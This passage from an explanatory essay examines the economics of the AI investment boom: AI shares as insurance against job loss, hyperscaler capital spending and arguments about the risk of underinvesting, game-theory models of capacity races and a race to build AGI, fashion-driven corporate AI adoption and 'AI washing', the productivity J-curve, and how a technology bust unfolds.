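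The extra amount the household will pay for AI shares depends on how likely it thinks the event is. The last column shows the difference in dividend yield (yearly dividends divided by price), which is roughly what the household gives up each year while it waits for the event.

| Yearly chance of the event | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio | Dividend yield given up |
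| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 points |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 points |

These figures assume that the event never causes human extinction. If it does one time in five, the ratio in the bottom row drops from 2.0 to 1.7, because AI shares are no use after extinction. Government payments to people who lose out would also make AI shares less valuable as insurance.

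The model gives a rough limit on the value of this insurance. If AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends, they are worth buying as insurance only if the investor thinks the event has at least a 1% chance of happening each year. An investor who puts the chance at 0.5% should pay no more than 1.4 times as much as for other shares, relative to dividends. An investor who expects AI companies' dividends to grow faster even without the event could pay more, but the extra would be for that growth, not for insurance.

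The limit also depends on how much the buyer stands to lose. Chen assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises steeply as consumption falls. After a 25% fall, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much, so the household should be willing to pay up to about 3.2 times what the insurance pays out on average. If the translator expected to lose only 10%, the limit would be about 1.5 times. Both figures apply to the first dollar of cover. Further cover is worth less as it makes up more of the loss.

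Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is in line with the model. This is weak evidence that people buy AI shares as insurance, since faster earnings growth explains some of the difference. Wealthy people own a large part of the stock market, and they tend to depend less on wages than the translator does, so they have less reason to pay for this protection.

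A broad index fund might already provide some of it. In Chen's model, dividends for the whole market rise by 50% after the event, because the economy grows so much. But Kogan and colleagues found that market returns tended to be lower when new inventions became more valuable, so the translator can't count on the whole market rising if AI takes her job.

Her savings may also be too small for the choice of fund to matter much. Suppose she has $20,000 saved and would lose $15,000 a year in income. If AI shares tripled in value, her $40,000 gain would replace the lost income for less than three years. If an index fund rose by 50%, her $10,000 gain would replace it for eight months. If she had $600,000 in the index fund, she would gain $300,000 from the same 50% rise, enough to replace the lost income for 20 years without buying any extra AI shares.

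AI shares can also fail to protect the translator when she needs it. AI might replace translators while competition keeps AI companies' profits low, or most of the profit might go to private companies whose shares she can't buy. The shares are the wrong insurance for an engineer at an AI chipmaker, who will probably do well anyway if AI succeeds. If spending on AI collapses, the engineer could lose her job and her savings at the same time.

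## The argument that investing too little is the greater risk

The executives who order data centres also fear missing out. They say a company that builds too much wastes money, but one that builds too little could lose its place in the most important technology of the next decade or more. Because this is partly a claim about costs, evidence can test it.

### What Pichai and Zuckerberg said, and what they did next

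In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said the infrastructure would be "widely useful for us" even if Alphabet built too much. NBC DFW reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument the same week. He saw a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but called their spending rational because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for 10 to 15 years.

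In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (quoted in Lazarus, 2025, *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). His example was a company that plans for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) to arrive in five years when it is possible in three. In the same interview he called a collapse of the boom "definitely a possibility", pointing to the railways and the dot-com bubble.

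Both men's companies have since spent far more. According to Rijo's figures, Alphabet's capital spending rose from 23% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 40% a year later. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and expects to spend roughly twice that in 2026.

In October 2026 Zuckerberg recalled on a podcast that late the previous year he had discussed writing a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion". He asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether it would work, and Wang replied that this was not clear at all (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that the bets had not yet come to fruition. In Meta's October results he said "Our investments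 are paying off" (Meta, 2026).

These admissions don't contradict the argument, which compares the sizes of two possible losses and doesn't require confidence that AI will pay off. But the comparison should also account for how likely AI is to succeed. Suppose building wastes $200 billion if AI disappoints. If AI has a 40% chance of success, building has the smaller expected loss only if being late would cost more than $300 billion. At a 10% chance, that threshold rises to $1.8 trillion.

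A board also can't use this argument to decide when to stop. Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is almost four times what it spent in 2024, the year of Pichai's remark, and an executive could use the same remark to defend either budget. To choose between them, a board needs to know what the next $10 billion would add.

### Four things that have to be true

The executives rarely spell out their premises, but the argument seems to need four:

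- The prize is large, and the companies that build for it keep much of it.
- A company that enters late forfeits most of the prize.
- Capacity that nobody needs yet keeps its value until somebody does.
- The company survives if it turns out to be wrong.

Cloud revenue suggests that demand for AI is growing fast enough that the rewards could be large, but it is less clear that the companies building it will keep the money. The blog essay *AI Capex Arms Race*, from early 2026, estimates that processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about $20 in 2020, and about $0.07 by early 2026 with a model of similar ability. Customers gain whenever prices fall like this, but sellers gain only if customers buy much more or move to newer, more expensive models.

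Meta is the best recent test of what happens to a latecomer. Its Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI group around Wang. Heavy spending had not given Meta a lead by July 2026, when Tangermann (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* that its model still trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on most tasks. Yet in September its AI assistant app, Muse, became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model.

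A late entrant can evidently still win users, but Meta had enormous sums to spend and popular apps to advertise in. Its experience is weak evidence of how a company that waits and saves its money would do.

Zuckerberg also fears depending on another company. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, connects the AI spending to Meta's years of running its apps on a platform that Apple controls. Wallace also points out that AI shopping agents could disrupt the advertising business that funds them. If such agents succeed, Meta may lose some advertising revenue no matter who builds them, so part of what it earned from its own agents would only replace that revenue.

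### How fast chips age

Pichai's remark that spare infrastructure is "widely useful" applies more to buildings than to the chips inside them. *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year instead of every two. Amazon took a $920 million charge in late 2024 for retiring some servers and networking equipment early. It then shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of technological change, particularly in AI. The investor Michael Burry estimates that hyperscalers will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming that their equipment will last longer than it does. *AI Capex Arms Race* doubts the exact figure but accepts that depreciation will be understated.

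Suppose a server costs $100 and rents for $40 in its first year, and the rent falls by 30% each year as better chips appear. Over five years it brings in $111. If it stands idle for the first two years because its owner built too early, it brings in only $43. On these numbers, a company that builds two years too early, rather than two years too late as in Zuckerberg's example, loses more than half of what it spent on servers.

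Actual rents may hold up better than that. Nvidia's finance chief said in May 2024 that a cloud provider could earn $5 in rent for each $1 spent on Nvidia-based servers, according to NBC DFW. At that ratio, a provider could lose much of the expected rent and still recover the purchase price, though it would also have to pay for power and buildings. But the figure is a seller's estimate from a period of shortage, when even older chips easily find users, so it is a poor guide to rents after overbuilding, when the premise matters.

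### Who would survive being wrong

Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success. He contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising money. Meta's accounts mostly support him. Its operating income fell 37% in the third quarter of 2026, to $13.0 billion, but Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the fall to a $10 billion legal settlement. Without the settlement, operating income would have been $22.9 billion. At that quarterly rate, a $200 billion loss would equal a little over two years of operating income.

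Meta has less spare cash than those profits suggest. Its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Dina cites a study in which Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, put Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion. In October a judge in New Mexico also ordered the company to pay $25 billion in penalties over a data privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal the order.

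Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, though it totaled $19.7 billion over twelve months, down 73%. Quarterly free cash flow fell by $33.5 billion from the same quarter of 2025, and higher capital spending accounts for about four-fifths of that drop. The rest came from weaker operating cash flow, partly because Alphabet built up inventory and waited for customers to pay. A company in this position can recover by cutting its spending, as long as it hasn't already promised the money to suppliers.

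AI developers have far less room for error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that if he bought enough computing for revenue of $1 trillion and earned $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes the remark as an example of restraint. Overinvesting can also be fatal for such a company, so Pichai's argument, which he limited to "us here", doesn't automatically apply to it.

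### Waiting to find out

A company that is unsure whether to build can often wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory of this option to wait, which is valuable because the company can learn more before making an irreversible investment.

Suppose a company with no rivals can spend $100 billion on data centres, and there is a 40% chance that a prize worth $300 billion exists. Building now earns an average of $20 billion (0.4 × 300 − 100), so it would pass an ordinary profitability test. But the company will learn in a year whether the prize exists. If it waits and builds only if the prize exists, it earns an average of $80 billion (0.4 × (300 − 100)), worth about $73 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Building now would therefore earn it about $53 billion less than waiting.

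The option to wait is valuable because the company can't get its money back once it builds. If it could sell unwanted data centres for what they cost, building now would earn the same $80 billion as waiting, but one year earlier, so it would have no reason to wait.

Long contracts reduce a company's option to wait. According to Dina, Alphabet's contracted commitments have grown from $811 billion at the end of June 2026 to more than $1 trillion now. A company can keep part of the option by building in stages, for example by securing land and power now and ordering chips once it knows more about demand. Servers and networking equipment make up most of Alphabet's technical investment, so it could postpone a large part of that investment.

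### Getting in before a rival

Waiting is less attractive when someone else might take the opportunity first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied preemption, which means investing sooner than one otherwise would to get ahead of a rival.

In their model, the cost of adopting a technology falls over time. Suppose the best time to go first is year five, when being first is worth $60 billion and being second is worth $20 billion. Each of two companies would rather move slightly early than come second, so one plans for year four, the other for year three, and so on. They stop moving earlier only when being first is also worth just $20 billion, so the threat of being beaten eliminates the leader's entire $40 billion advantage.

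Fudenberg and Tirole show that rewards need not equalize in this way when there are more than two companies. With two companies, if going first brings only a small advantage, both may wait until a late date that suits them both. Uncertainty can also lead rivals to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds that rivals may both hold back even in a race for a single prize, like marathon runners who pace one another before the sprint.

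In the $100 billion example, the choice depends on how likely a rival is to build first. Suppose that building now would keep the rival out, and that a company that waits gets nothing if the rival builds. Waiting is still better unless the rival is more than about 72% likely to build. If the company's existing business would also lose $150 billion whenever the rival builds and the prize exists, the threshold drops to about 41%.

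### A game in which both companies lose

Suppose two companies have to decide at the same time, without waiting for news. Each can spend $100 billion to build. The $300 billion prize exists with probability 0.4. A company that builds alone takes all of it, and two builders split it. If the prize exists, a company that holds back while its rival builds loses $150 billion of its existing business. The table shows one company's expected result in billions of dollars.

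| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company builds | 0.4 × 150 − 100 = −40 | 0.4 × 300 − 100 = +20 |
| Company holds back | 0.4 × −150 = −60 | 0 |

A company that builds loses $40 billion instead of $60 billion if its rival also builds, and gains $20 billion instead of nothing if its rival holds back. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies build. Each then expects to lose $40 billion, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. An index fund that owns both companies expects them to lose a total of $80 billion. The companies can't easily agree to hold back, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit capacity.

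In July 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, called AI spending a "cycle of competitive escalation". He took the remarks by Pichai and Zuckerberg that month as support for his view that game theory, rather than revenue, was driving the spending.

The result depends on the loss, L, that a company suffers by holding back. If its rival builds, the company expects to lose 0.4 × L by staying out and $40 billion by building, so building is better only if L is more than $100 billion. If L is $80 billion, the company expects to lose $32 billion by staying out, so it should leave the market to its rival. One company building while the other stays out is then a stable outcome. Each would still prefer to be the builder, so both may build by mistake if each expects the other to stay out.

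Alphabet might face a loss above the threshold, because its search advertising could suffer if people ask a rival's AI instead. A neocloud has no older business to protect, so its loss, L, is close to zero. If it expects its rival to build, it should stay out unless the prize is worth more than $500 billion, because it would have only a 40% chance of getting half the prize.

The choice also depends on how likely the prize is to exist. With the original $150 billion loss, a company does best by building, whatever its rival does, if that chance is above one in three. If it is above two in three, both companies can build and still make money on average. Only between those two figures does each company do best by building even though both lose money on average if they both build. Executives who put the chance at 80% would therefore be right to build even if their rivals did too.

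How quickly chips age can also decide whether the race loses money. If each company could recover $67 billion of its $100 billion when the prize doesn't exist, each would expect to break even. Suppose 65% of the money goes into servers, as at Alphabet, and the rest into buildings that last 20 years. Suppose also that both lose value evenly over time and that finding another use for them takes two years. If servers last six years, about $75 billion is left, and each company expects to gain about $5 billion. If servers last three years, only about $53 billion is left, and each expects to lose about $8 billion. The companies may recover less than this, since both would be looking for other uses at the same time.

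### Losses that fall on everyone

Tan's paper is about a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work people do. The first company or country to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the prize is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side D, including the side that waited:

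- The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following once V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π), which rises with D.

Suppose I is 100, π is 80%, D is 400 and the follower gets nothing. The players race once the prize is above 125, but leading has a positive expected value only above 225. At a prize of 200, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower 80, so each prefers to lead, even at a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the players still race above 125, but leading has a positive expected value only above 375. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes at which the players invest at negative expected value, and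 it doesn't slow the race.

The two companies in the earlier game also invest at an expected loss, so Tan's new point is that a bigger disaster need not deter them if it would hit them whether or not they invested. But most of the loss from an unwanted data centre falls on its owner and lenders, and a company can avoid it by not building. Tan's result applies better to side effects of a bust, such as higher borrowing costs for every technology company.

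Sharing the prize would shrink the range and, with the original numbers, eliminate it once the follower gets about 31%. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on the assumption that latecomers lose almost everything. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, so D would no longer be the same for both sides.

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, which leaves out the possibility that both hold back. Suppose the two companies in the earlier game would each lose an extra $50 billion if either of them built. If the rival builds, building is still better, at −90 against −110. If the rival holds back, building now yields −30, so holding back is better. Each company now does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint is stable.

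*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of problem with two firms developing a technology that might permanently end both firms' profits. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop by a definite point. If they learn this too slowly, or if each doubts that the other would ever stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Learning moderately faster can make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to let the other stop first.

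Technology companies publish their capital spending every quarter, but they sign contracts years ahead. A company that stopped ordering today would keep reporting high spending for some time, so its rivals might not notice soon enough to follow.

### Share returns after heavy investment

Shareholders in companies that invest heavily have tended to earn poor returns afterwards. Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, compared each American company's capital spending, as a share of its sales, with its average over the previous three years. Shares in the companies with the largest increases later returned roughly 2 percentage points a year less than shares in similar companies with the smallest. The effect was stronger among companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers have the most freedom to spend. It was significant only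 in periods when hostile takeovers, which threaten managers who waste money, were less common.

This fits the idea that managers overbuild and investors are slow to notice, but it could also happen without anyone making a mistake. When investors require a lower return, more projects are worth doing, so companies invest more and their shares then earn less. An average gap of 2 points a year is also small compared with the swings in AI shares, so it is little help in predicting how any one company's shares will perform.

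Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips (2010) studied whole industries in *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*. In competitive industries, high share prices, investment and fundraising tended to come before sharp falls in operating cash flow and poor share returns. In industries dominated by a few companies, the pattern was weak and mostly statistically insignificant. Hoberg and Phillips suggest that companies in competitive industries don't fully account for how much everyone's new capacity will reduce profits, the same problem as in the two-firm game.

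Alphabet closely resembles the cash-rich companies with sharply rising investment that worried Titman and his colleagues. Hoberg and Phillips's results are a stronger warning for the crowded markets around the hyperscalers, such as AI applications and rented chips, because only a handful of companies dominate cloud computing itself.

### The reply that demand exceeds capacity

The companies answer that demand for computing already exceeds what they can supply, so they aren't gambling on a future prize. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that "we continue to be supply constrained". Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year, and existing customers were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50%. The models that Google sells to developers were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

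This is the best evidence against Cahn's view that fear is driving the spending. A company with a queue of paying customers would want to expand even if it had no rivals. The game above would describe its position badly, because in that game the prize probably doesn't exist.

A shortage means there is too little capacity at today's prices, which might be too low to repay the investment. It also reflects only current demand, while much of the capacity the companies are ordering will open in later years. At the end of June, Alphabet had a cloud backlog of $514 billion in signed orders it had yet to fill. Its own contracted commitments were more than 50% larger, at $811 billion. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Alphabet also needs computing for search and its other products, and it still has to pay running costs out of the backlog revenue.

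Some of the backlog may also disappear when Alphabet needs it most. Dina reports that in October the International Monetary Fund described the revenue commitments behind AI deals as "wrong-way risk", because the promised revenue is likely to fail when the investment it was supposed to pay for does.

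## Companies that adopt AI because others do

Pichai says demand for computing exceeds supply, but whether that demand lasts depends on why customers are buying. Some customers are companies, such as insurers and retailers, that use AI but don't build it. They will probably renew their contracts if AI saves them money, but if they bought it mainly because their rivals did, demand could boom for a year or two and then drop.

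### Executives on their own motives

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged investing in some technologies out of fear of falling behind, before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. So at least 27% acknowledged making such investments without agreeing with the principle that would justify them.

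The question was about technology in general and didn't cover how much money was involved, so the answers can't show what share of AI spending comes from fear. A company can also have good reason to pay for a small trial before it knows what a technology is worth. IBM sells AI and consulting, and its vice chairman writes in the study's foreword that leaders who aren't using AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete", a claim that encourages the same fear the survey measures.

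In a survey of technology chiefs, IBM (2026) found that 80% had a mandate from their chief executive to transform the company with AI. Only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) they expected to deploy within a year. Such mandates show how one executive's worry can lead to purchases in departments that never asked for AI, though they don't prove that companies are imitating each other.

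### Why organizations grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard account of imitation among organizations in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that pressures from inside and outside push organizations in the same field to become more alike, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts. DiMaggio and Powell described three such pressures, which might affect an insurer as follows:

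- Coercion: a large client won't sign a contract until the insurer explains how it uses AI.
- Imitation under uncertainty: the board can't tell whether AI will reduce the cost of claims, so it copies the market leader.
- Professional norms: the insurer's managers went to the same business schools and conferences as its rivals' managers, and learned the same idea of what a modern insurer does.

A company can gain from copying others that adopt AI even if they know no more than it does, because clients, directors and investors approve of companies that look modern. This differs from an information cascade, in which a company copies others because they may know more.

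That approval can shift from one technique to the next. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of progress. People expect managers to choose efficient methods and keep improving them. When nobody can tell which method is best, managers can meet both expectations by using whatever others currently believe in. A technique that every company has used for ten years no longer looks like progress, so managers always want a new one. Consultants, business schools, management gurus and the business press compete to supply it, and AI vendors now do the same.

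Directors can also spread fashions from one company to another. Van Bekkum and Zhang studied guidelines on how much company stock executives should own, and concluded that directors had spread the guidelines even though they had little or no economic effect. A director who has seen one company's AI plan could similarly ask why another company doesn't have one.

Quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve a product, show how quickly a fashion can pass. By one estimate that Abrahamson cites, 90% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue) adopted them in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. Abrahamson thinks managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that might solve real problems, and sometimes the techniques do.

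### Reputation, pay and performance

If fashion brings approval, companies should benefit from adopting a fashionable technology even when it does not improve their business. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) tested this on 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared on Fortune's lists of most admired companies and had reported their budgets for eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship software. Wang also counted how often the press mentioned each company in articles about a technology that was gaining popularity.

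| | Companies that the press linked to the technology | Companies that invested in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation, next year | 0.52% higher for each 1% more mentions | Higher |
| Chief executive's pay, next year | About 0.27% higher for each 1% more mentions | About $45,000 higher for each $1 million invested |
| Financial performance | No difference | Worse the next year, better by the third |

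Financial performance here is the sum of a company's returns on assets, equity and sales. The link between press mentions and reputation held even for companies that had not invested at the time. Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage peaked did not gain in reputation.

Taken literally, the pay figure means that a chief executive who approved a $20 million project would earn $900,000 more the next year, whether or not the project worked. Some of the estimates can't hold for large sums. Wang reports that each $1 million of investment was associated with 0.66 extra points of reputation on a scale of 1 to 10. At that rate, $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale past the top.

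The higher pay may have another explanation. *CEO Pay and Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, Kim and Saint-Jacques, 2015), a preliminary study, found that chief executives are paid more at companies that use technology intensively, and suggested that technology lets the winners in a market grow larger. That could explain why investment goes with higher pay, but it less easily explains why press mentions do. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) had earlier found a similar pattern for management techniques such as total quality management. Companies associated with these techniques were more admired and paid their chief executives more, but did not perform better.

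The 109 companies were large and mostly successful, and Wang did not assign technologies to them at random. Journalists may write more about companies whose reputations are already rising. Even so, the study suggests that executives can gain from a fashionable technology at least two years before shareholders do.

### New names and AI talk

Share prices can respond to a label even faster. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999. According to Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, their shares beat the market by around 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement, and the effect was similar regardless of how much a company's business involved the internet. The gains did not fade soon afterwards, but these companies changed their names before the bubble burst. Almost all of them traded outside the main exchanges,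 in markets where a few eager buyers can move a price substantially.

Lamont found 33 AI-related name changes on the major American exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026, including 17 in 2025. As far as he knows, most of them caused no dramatic jump in the share price. The exceptions came in April 2026, when the former shoe company Allbirds became NewBird AI and its shares rose 582% in a day. Shares in Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550, rose 129% after it added ".AI" to its name. Allbirds was worth only $148 million even after the jump, so these cases are weak evidence of how investors value Nvidia.

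In *AI Rebrands*, Farran (2026) counted 28 American-listed companies that had rebranded or pivoted toward AI since 2023. With each company measured at its peak, their combined value was $8.7 billion (106%) higher than in the week before the change. More than half of that gain had disappeared by July 2026. Both the gain and the fall partly reflect the choice to measure each company at its peak. Small companies' shares swing widely, so this method would show a large gain followed by a fall even if the new name had no effect.

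Some studies of what companies say about AI have much larger samples. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) covers 721 American companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to mid-2024. It measures "AI talk" by how much managers say about in-house AI investment in their prepared remarks to investors. It measures "AI walk" by the share of a company's jobs that involve AI, based on employees' online résumés.

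Companies that talk more about AI also tend to employ more AI staff, mainly because they are larger and richer. But when a company talks about AI more than it usually does, it doesn't hire more AI staff over the next two years. Before 2019, such talk did predict hiring. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, which covers 2005 to 2018, likewise found that investors distinguished substantive AI plans from opportunistic mentions. AI talk may therefore have become less informative as it became more common.

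In a later version of Li's study, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk came with an extra share return of 0.2% over the three days around the results, which reversed to −1.9% within a year. The same increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but came with an extra 9.3% over 12 months. The long-run result for talk is not very stable, since in the July 2025 draft talk still went with higher returns after a year, though less so for companies that hired nobody.

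Executives' pay also seems to matter. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least, but hiring hardly differed between the two groups. Companies also talked more about AI, without hiring more, in the week before they sold new shares. Investors rewarded AI talk in that week roughly seven times as much as at other times.

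Li's measure can misjudge ordinary adopters that buy AI instead of building it. Before ChatGPT, a company that wanted AI often had to hire specialists, but now it can pay to use an existing model. Li tries to count only talk about in-house work, but a company that announced an AI team and then bought a good product instead would still appear to have done nothing.

Companies can also use talk of AI to make bad news more acceptable. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, reported in The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing money troubles. A company's announcement that AI has replaced workers is therefore poor evidence that AI did their work.

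### Have adopters gained anything?

In IBM's 2025 survey, executives said that 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. Some of the initiatives that fell short of an ambitious target may still have made money. Even so, 85% of the executives expected a positive return by 2027 from AI that improves efficiency and cuts costs.

PwC, a consulting firm that sells AI services, surveyed 4,454 chief executives for its *29th Global CEO Survey* (January 2026). More than half said AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs, and 12% said it had done both.

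A quarter of the companies in the S&P index now say they have measurable benefits from AI, up from 14% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* (2026). The figure counts every company that made the claim, whether or not it published a measurement. The article contrasts this with a finding by Britain's Office for National Statistics that more firms are using AI in more places but few use it intensively. That pattern is consistent with companies adopting AI for show, but also with companies being at an early stage of learning to use it.

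Surveys with better samples find similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues at universities and central banks, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These figures are still executives' estimates, but the researchers aimed to represent ordinary firms and were not selling a product.

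*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects above 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about agents that can complete whole tasks.

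The most favourable figures come from company accounts. The asset manager Mirova summarizes research in which companies that disclosed using AI cut their cost of goods sold, relative to sales, by 23% the following year. I doubt AI caused a drop that large, because at a company where those costs were 60% of sales, it would add about 14 percentage points to the profit margin within a year. Companies that disclose AI use probably differ from other companies in ways that also affect their costs.

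### Early losses as the cost of learning

Defenders of AI spending can accept most of these results and still say it is too soon to judge. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made the best-known version of this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A broadly useful technology pays off only after companies retrain staff and redesign their work. Official statistics mostly leave out the value these investments create, so measured productivity is too low while companies are investing and too high later, when the investments pay off. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, like a letter J.

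Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims staff who each handle 1,000 claims a year. In the first year of its AI project, 100 of them stop handling claims and work on redesigning the process.

| Claims handled per employee | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The redesign works | 1,000 | 900 | 1,150 |
| The redesign fails | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

Measured productivity drops by 10% in year 1 whether the redesign works or fails, so the first year's figures can't show which is happening. If it works, the insurer makes up the 100,000 lost claims within eight months of year 2, but if it fails, the insurer never makes them up.

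After counting hidden investments of this kind linked to research, software and computers, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The companies Wang studied similarly had worse results the year after they invested and better ones by the third year. Most of the eight technologies also stayed in use after they went out of fashion, unlike quality circles.

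*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson, uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older businesses. Among companies that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster. If AI projects helped put other early adopters out of business, the average gain for all early adopters would be smaller than the survivors' results suggest. The study also covers AI in factories before generative AI, so it can't show how long chatbots should take to pay off in an office.

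The J-curve is easy to misuse, because any failing project can claim to be at the bottom of one. The historical examples are mostly technologies that turned out to be useful, so naturally their curves turned upward. To apply the argument to AI, a company needs evidence that its losses are buying something:

| What to measure | If the company is learning | If it is wasting money |
| --- | --- | --- |
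| Output per hour, counting time spent correcting AI's mistakes | Dips, then rises above the old level | Never rises above the old level |
| Cost of each new AI project | Falls as staff reuse what they have learned | Stays about the same |
| Staff use of AI once managers stop requiring it | Continues | Drops |
| Time saved | Goes into more output or lower costs | Disappears |

An insurer with 40 branches could get much of this evidence by choosing 20 at random to receive the system first. After two years, it could compare claims handled, errors and costs between the two groups, including any branches that had stopped using the system. Comparing eager branches with reluctant ones would be misleading because the eager ones may have been better run from the start.

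Companies rarely publish results like these, and a cloud provider's revenue can't replace them, because an insurer that is learning from its use of AI may pay the same bill as one that is wasting its money while their contracts last.

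## What happens when a technology boom fails

If many companies stop renewing their AI contracts, the boom could end in a bust, meaning a large and lasting fall in prices and new investment. A bust can start and become severe without debt, but debt speeds it up and spreads the losses to people who never bought shares.

### From doubt to lost jobs

The stages below often overlap, and a bust can stop at any of them.

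| Stage | What happens | Does it need borrowed money? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt about revenue | Investors lower their forecasts and share prices fall | No |
| Closed markets | Companies can't sell new shares or bonds on acceptable terms | No, but companies with loans to replace suffer most |
| Cancelled orders | Companies build less and their suppliers lose sales | No |
| Write-downs | Companies admit that their assets are worth less than their accounts show | No |
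| Defaults | Companies fail to pay their lenders | Yes |
| Layoffs | Builders and suppliers cut staff | No |
| Lower household wealth | People spend less because their shares and pensions have lost value | No, but investors who borrowed make the fall deeper |

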